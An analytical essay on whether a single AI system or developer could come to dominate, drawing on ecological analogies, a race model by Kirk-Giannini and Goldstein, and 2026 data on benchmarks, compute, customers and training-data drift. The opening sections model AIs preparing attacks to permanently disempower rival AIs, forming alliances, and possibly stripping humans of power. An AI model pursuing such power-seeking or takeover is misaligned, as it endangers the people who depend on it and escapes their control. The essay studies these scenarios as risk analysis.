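Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20 days and the lag is 15 days, the defence is ready on day 35 and the leader wins. If the lag is only five days, the defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. The defender therefore has to prepare faster than the attacker to make up for starting late.

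Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which someone expects the lag to be months but attack and defence to take only days. Given the probabilities in the example, the chance that one AI wins is at least 92%. This figure illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast. Someone who expects short lags and easy defences would get a much lower number.

In the model, the time an AI takes to become powerful doesn't affect the outcome, because it is the same for both AIs and delays the attack and the defence equally. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's emphasis on speed, but speed can still matter if more capable AIs prepare their attacks and defences faster. Suppose the lag is 30 days, an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. The defence is ready on day 50, before the attack on day 60. If both preparation times are halved but the lag stays the same, the attack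 comes on day 30 and the defence isn't ready until day 40, so the leader wins.

The model defines an attack as something that permanently disempowers an undefended rival, so it can show when such an attack would come in time but not whether one is possible. For example, deleting an AI's files would not eliminate it if its developers had a copy on computers the attacker couldn't reach.

### Alliances and bargains

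The simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model has only two AIs. With more AIs, the weaker ones could unite against the leader. If the leader controls 40% of the available power and three rivals control 20% each, it is stronger than any one of them but weaker than all three together. Strategic AIs could recognise a growing threat and act before it became overwhelming, which none of the species in the seven ecological cases could do.

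An alliance may have to form early, though. With dx/dt = x², the leader has a capability of about 2.4 at time 0.5 and each follower has 2.0, so if capabilities simply add up, two followers together are stronger than the leader. By time 0.9, it would take 11 followers to equal it. If growth is explosive, the lead may look unimportant until it is too late to stop the leader. Followers may also disagree about who should bear the burden of stopping the leader, or one may hope to benefit by joining it.

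Rivals make domination by one AI less likely but don't rule it out. Several AIs are much more likely to persist if the race is close, growth is steady, and each can protect its computers and supplies. Under those conditions, the leader gains little from its head start, and the others have time to respond.

Fighting may also leave AIs worse off than sharing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs cannot avoid conflict through bargaining, but two AIs that expected a destructive war might agree to divide resources according to their strength. The agreement would need some way to stop one side from breaking it after growing stronger.

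If competing AIs created a common authority with the power to enforce an agreement among them, they might produce a singleton. Competition would then end through cooperation, with all the original AIs still present.

### Would several AIs be safer for humans?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humans would fare better if many AIs survived than if one took over. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes over, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth should be on humanity's side, and these might protect people or help them form alliances. Growiec and Prettner expect humans to lose power and resources even if AIs compete.

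The hopeful case depends partly on how independent the AIs' values are. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of sharing human values, the probability that at least one does is about 65%, but it is only 10% if all ten come from the same training method and succeed or fail together. Several companies copying one flawed method would therefore provide much less protection than the same number of AIs with independent values.

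Even one friendly AI might not be enough, because it could be too weak to protect anyone or might have to neglect humans to keep up with its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that humans could be casualties of a long war between AIs. They still prefer several AIs because they judge that such conflict would be too rare to outweigh the benefits.

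## How AI competition in 2026 compares, condition by condition

Whether anything dominates AI in 2026 depends on whether the competing type is a single model, a developer that builds a succession of models, or a technical method that many developers use.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, show how much the choice matters. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Since then, only reasoning models have set new overall records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from more than 50 tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and Google and Anthropic had released theirs by the end of February. The method took over the top of the index while the developers went on competing, much as rival organisms now share oxygen-producing photosynthesis.

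A type can also be broader than one developer, such as all the AI companies in one country. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so dominance looks much stronger between countries than between companies. Types could also be defined by who owns the computers, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

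### A broad advantage

In November 2026 the two strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares them on several tests, and neither wins them all:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | First | Second |
| Hard physics problems | First | Second |
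| Factual knowledge | First | Second |
| Scientific research tasks | Behind Astra | First |
| Building interactive 3D scenes | 1,271 | 1,318 |
| Robotics | 75 | 79 |

The models' overall ranking depends on the tests used. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first across 206 professional tasks but rated it bad at software engineering. The previous versions had a similar split. Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Fable scored 164. However, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable led in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

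The margins are also small in users' votes. On the Arena website, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's rating in March 2026 as 1,503, followed by xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. If the ratings work as they do in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, at 1,424, would still win about 39% of its contests with Anthropic.

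Leads are also short. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks, and none has lasted 100 days. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the same turnover in business: OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025, then Google became the company to beat, and by spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses.

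Leadership has been more stable among developers than among models. The top place on the index passed from one developer to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. But judging by release dates, an OpenAI model held it for about four-fifths of that time, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model and usually responded to a rival within weeks. The ninth change is doubtful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's later scores, but Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in an earlier version, and each score is uncertain by several points.

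The lead may change too often for any competitor to drive out the rest, as Hutchinson suggested for plankton. However, these rankings mostly cover released models, and a developer could have a much larger lead with an unreleased one.

### Whether a lead compounds

An advantage that is small today could still produce dominance if it grew. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled developers who divide their investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding. Each developer i tries to maximise

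uᵢ = average over rivals j of [Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)] − c(xᵢ)

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's skill at ability k, and wₖ is how much that ability counts. The function σ turns a difference in skill into a probability of winning a comparison, and c is the cost of the developer's total investment, xᵢ. A developer therefore gains from its skill only through comparisons with its rivals.

Raman and colleagues proved that the gaps between developers eventually close if extra investment brings ever smaller gains and a developer that trails in some ability still has enough room to improve it. These assumptions exclude growth in which a 10% lead becomes an 11-fold one. The proof therefore explains how rivals could catch up, but we need data to find out whether they do.

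The group compared this with Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations, recorded between March 2024 and September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next model gained about 4.8 points more. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

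Some of this narrowing may be an artefact of measurement. As more models join a leaderboard, the tenth-best will tend to move closer to the top even if no developer is catching up. Voters may also find it harder to tell excellent answers apart, which would compress the ratings even if real differences grew. Neither problem easily explains why developers gained most in the categories where they were weak, and Raman and colleagues found that random error in the ratings doesn't fully explain it either.

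A lead could most plausibly compound if a developer's AI helps build its successor. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. These statements could both be true if AI now supplies a large part of each gain while other sources of progress supply less, keeping the overall pace about the same.

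Newer measurements are inconclusive. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures how much AI the researchers use rather than how much faster they work, and the growth cannot continue for long, since doubling monthly for a year would be a 4,000-fold increase. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose linearly after the first reasoning models appeared, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, so steady gains on the index have required rapidly growing resources.

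Even a large speed-up would not by itself widen the gap between developers. For a lead to compound, the leader has to gain more from its AI than its rivals gain from theirs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have strong models. The Arena results suggest that no developer had pulled ahead in this way by September 2026. They are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do research with almost no human help.

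### A shared supply of computers

AI developers need much the same things, especially chips, electricity and skilled researchers. In this respect their habitat is fairly uniform, like nutrient-rich water in which all the plankton compete for light. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

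| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Economists often measure concentration by the effective number of competitors, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. Five developers with equal capacity would score 5, and if one of them held nearly all of it, the score would be close to 1. The median estimates here give about 4.5, so capacity was spread quite evenly among these five. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, which leaves a large amount that others could bid for.

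OpenAI leads in computing capacity, but Anthropic is growing faster. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If capacity grew in step with spending from the end of 2025, Anthropic would catch up after about 16 months, in spring 2027.

Ownership of computing capacity is more concentrated than use, and becoming more so. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* adds that about three-quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed, whereas the other large owners rely mostly on Nvidia.

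A developer that rents its computers depends on companies that may also be its rivals. SpaceX, which has absorbed the developer xAI, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. For now, renting helps several developers persist, because they can compete without first building their own data centres. But an owner could cut off a competitor, even one with better models, if it decided that using the computers for its own models was worth more than the rent. It therefore seems easier for an owner of computers to become dominant than for a model to do so, though five companies still share most of the computing supply.

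### Customers with different needs

Customers make the habitat less uniform because some want the most capable model and others want one cheap enough to run all day. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores about as well on Artificial Analysis' index as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Developers also have lasting strengths. After adjusting the Arena ratings for each developer's overall quality, Raman and colleagues found that in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently strong in creative writing. They also model why such strengths can last. If each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in a different ability, one stable outcome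 is for each to invest only in its own speciality. Specialisation increased at first but has decreased recently.

Some users have a reason to avoid the most popular model. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players score only for valid answers that nobody else gives. Two people who use the same model tend to get the same answers, so a player may do better with a weaker model that few others use. The results suggest that such models would keep some of the market.

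This resembles growth when rare, the ecological test for coexistence, because a model becomes more useful to these customers as fewer of their competitors use it. The benefit applies only where customers value novelty, as in advertising or fiction. A programmer who wants correct code gains nothing from an unusual answer and may prefer the model that colleagues already know.

Neutral figures on who uses which model are scarce. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, publishes its traffic. Raman and colleagues found that this traffic became more dispersed between January 2025 and August 2026, with the effective number of developers rising 2.7-fold and the effective number of models 2.4-fold. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its customers probably switch models more readily than most, since the service makes switching easy. It also chooses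 the model automatically for some requests.

Business spending looks more concentrated. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) cite a 2025 survey of 495 US companies by Menlo Ventures, which estimated that three providers received 88% of spending on direct access to language models and that one provider had 54% of the market for coding. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source. Its figures and OpenRouter's may both be roughly right, because they cover different customers and OpenRouter measures text processed rather than spending.

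### Text that trains the next models

A dominant AI model might alter its surroundings by filling the internet with its own writing, as *Gilbertiodendron* seems to alter its surroundings with its shade and litter. Developers train later models on text from the internet, and some of that text is already AI-written. Liu and Han cite an analysis of 900,000 web pages first found in April 2025, in which detection software flagged 74% as containing some AI-written text.

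To test the idea, Liu and Han set up a closed loop of eight small open models from six organisations. Each model wrote continuations of short passages, which together formed a pool of 2,100 texts. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of every model on the whole pool, had the new copies write the next pool, and repeated this for five generations. In one version, all eight models wrote equal shares of the pool. In others, Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 28%, 50% or 90%.

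All the models drifted towards longer words and fewer common ones such as "the" and "of". In the equal pool, the rate of these common words fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Giving Phi-2 a larger share of the pool did not bring the other models closer to its writing. Even when Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other models ended up further from Phi-2's writing than in the equal pool.

Phi-2's dominance mainly slowed the drift. Liu and Han traced the path that each model's writing took in the equal pool, then measured how far the models in the Phi-2 pools were behind on that path and how far they had left it. They subtracted the differences between two runs of the equal pool. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, being behind accounted for 72% of the remaining difference in one run and 64% in the other. After five generations, these models had drifted only about as far as the equal pool's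 models had after two or three. When Phi-2 wrote 50%, being behind and leaving the path accounted for about equal shares of the difference.

The effect depended on which model was dominant. When SmolLM2 or Qwen3 wrote half of the pool instead, the drift slowed less or not at all. Adding human writing also slowed the drift. The models' writing became much more alike when measured with one program, but hardly at all when measured with another.

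This is evidence against the idea that a dominant supplier automatically makes later models resemble its own. But the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the experiment measured writing style, not ability or sales. Liu and Han also did not try to imitate how developers select and filter their training text. A dominant developer could still alter its surroundings in other ways, for example if customers build software that works only with its products.

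### Checks on the leader

AI developers have no natural predators, but governments and customers can hold them back. The clearest recent case came in February 2026, when the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded the company from government contracts. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) treats the designation as the government asserting control over a strategic technology. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Anthropic still had the top-ranked model in November, so losing one large customer did not stop it from competing.

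A model can also lead the rankings without being on the market. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index, nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model, but it was not available for use (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its higher score could not attract customers while it was unavailable.

Whether such checks prevent dominance depends on whom they affect. A restriction on the strongest developer gives weaker rivals room to grow, much as a predator does when it prefers to eat the strongest competitor. A rule that applies to every developer may instead strengthen the largest ones, if only they can easily afford to comply.

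Governments also have reasons to keep alternatives available. Grogan argues that they will favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government that holds a copy can keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

### What rivals can copy

AI differs most from the animal and plant cases in that developers can copy their rivals. A developer can read about a rival's method, download an open-weight model, or train its own model on a rival model's answers.

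Grogan's main example is DeepSeek's R1. He credits the model's efficiency to published techniques, including a design that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. He writes that R1 matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, and concludes that training large models gives no lasting protection from competitors.

That conclusion goes too far. Five weeks after o1's full release, DeepSeek's R1 came close to it but did not match it, scoring 139.7 on Epoch AI's index to o1's 142.7. The reported cost covers a final training run and leaves out the research before it. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs, so the cost of a final run greatly understates the spending needed to stay at the front.

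Open-weight models have also remained behind closed ones. Stanford HAI reports that the gap nearly disappeared in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at about four months in the first part of 2026. The gap may be longer for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026.

A leader has trouble keeping a method to itself when followers can copy it within a few months, but copying alone cannot take a follower past the leader. At the index's recent pace, a four-month delay is a gap of about five points, though the gap would be much larger if AI began to improve itself much faster.

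Training on a rival's answers might shorten the delay, because the follower can learn from the finished product without knowing how the rival made it. Liu and Han's experiment shows that models can train on each other's text for several generations without becoming copies of the main supplier. The experiment does not show how much ability a developer could gain by selecting a rival's best answers to train on, as a company trying to catch up would do.

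Computing capacity is much harder to copy than training methods. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a rival that knew exactly how OpenAI trained its models would still need enough computing capacity to do the same.

### Disturbance and newcomers

AI competition is frequently disturbed. New models arrive every few weeks, and reasoning models changed what developers had to be good at. This kind of disturbance favours whoever adapts fastest, which could be the current leader.

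Newcomers can still get close to the leading models. Thinking Machines released its Inkling models in July 2026, and the better of the two scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, about what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 11 months earlier. The Chinese developer Moonshot did better the same month with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 157.3, a level no closed model had reached before March.

Established companies can also recover after falling behind. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick trailed the leading model by nearly 12 points in April 2025. A year later its Muse Spark was six points behind, and in September 2026 a newer version trailed only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the index published by Artificial Analysis.

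Reaching the top has been much harder. Dozens of organisations have released models since February 2024, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the Epoch Capabilities Index. It seems fairly easy to stay near the front but very expensive to lead, which is consistent with a small group of leaders lasting for some time.

### Plans, mergers and agreements

Unlike species, AI developers can decide to stop competing. Two of them could merge and immediately become dominant, even if neither was on course to do so by competing. SpaceX's absorption of xAI did not reduce the number of leading developers, but a merger between two of the current leaders would, even though neither had failed.

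Developers and their suppliers also own parts of each other. Grogan describes how Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then spent heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Google has also invested in Anthropic and rents computers to it, although the two sell competing models. Google therefore gains when Anthropic succeeds, so it has less reason to drive Anthropic out of the market. The same ties could let a few large companies control developers that look independent.

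Planning can help or hinder dominance. A leader can buy chips years in advance to keep them from rivals, or hold back a model that would reveal its methods. Weaker developers can pool their computers, and governments can block a merger or require a company to give competitors access to its computing capacity. Any of these decisions could change the outcome within months, so the pattern of leads since 2024 is a less reliable guide to future AI competition than repeated measurements of a forest's edge are to how that edge will move.
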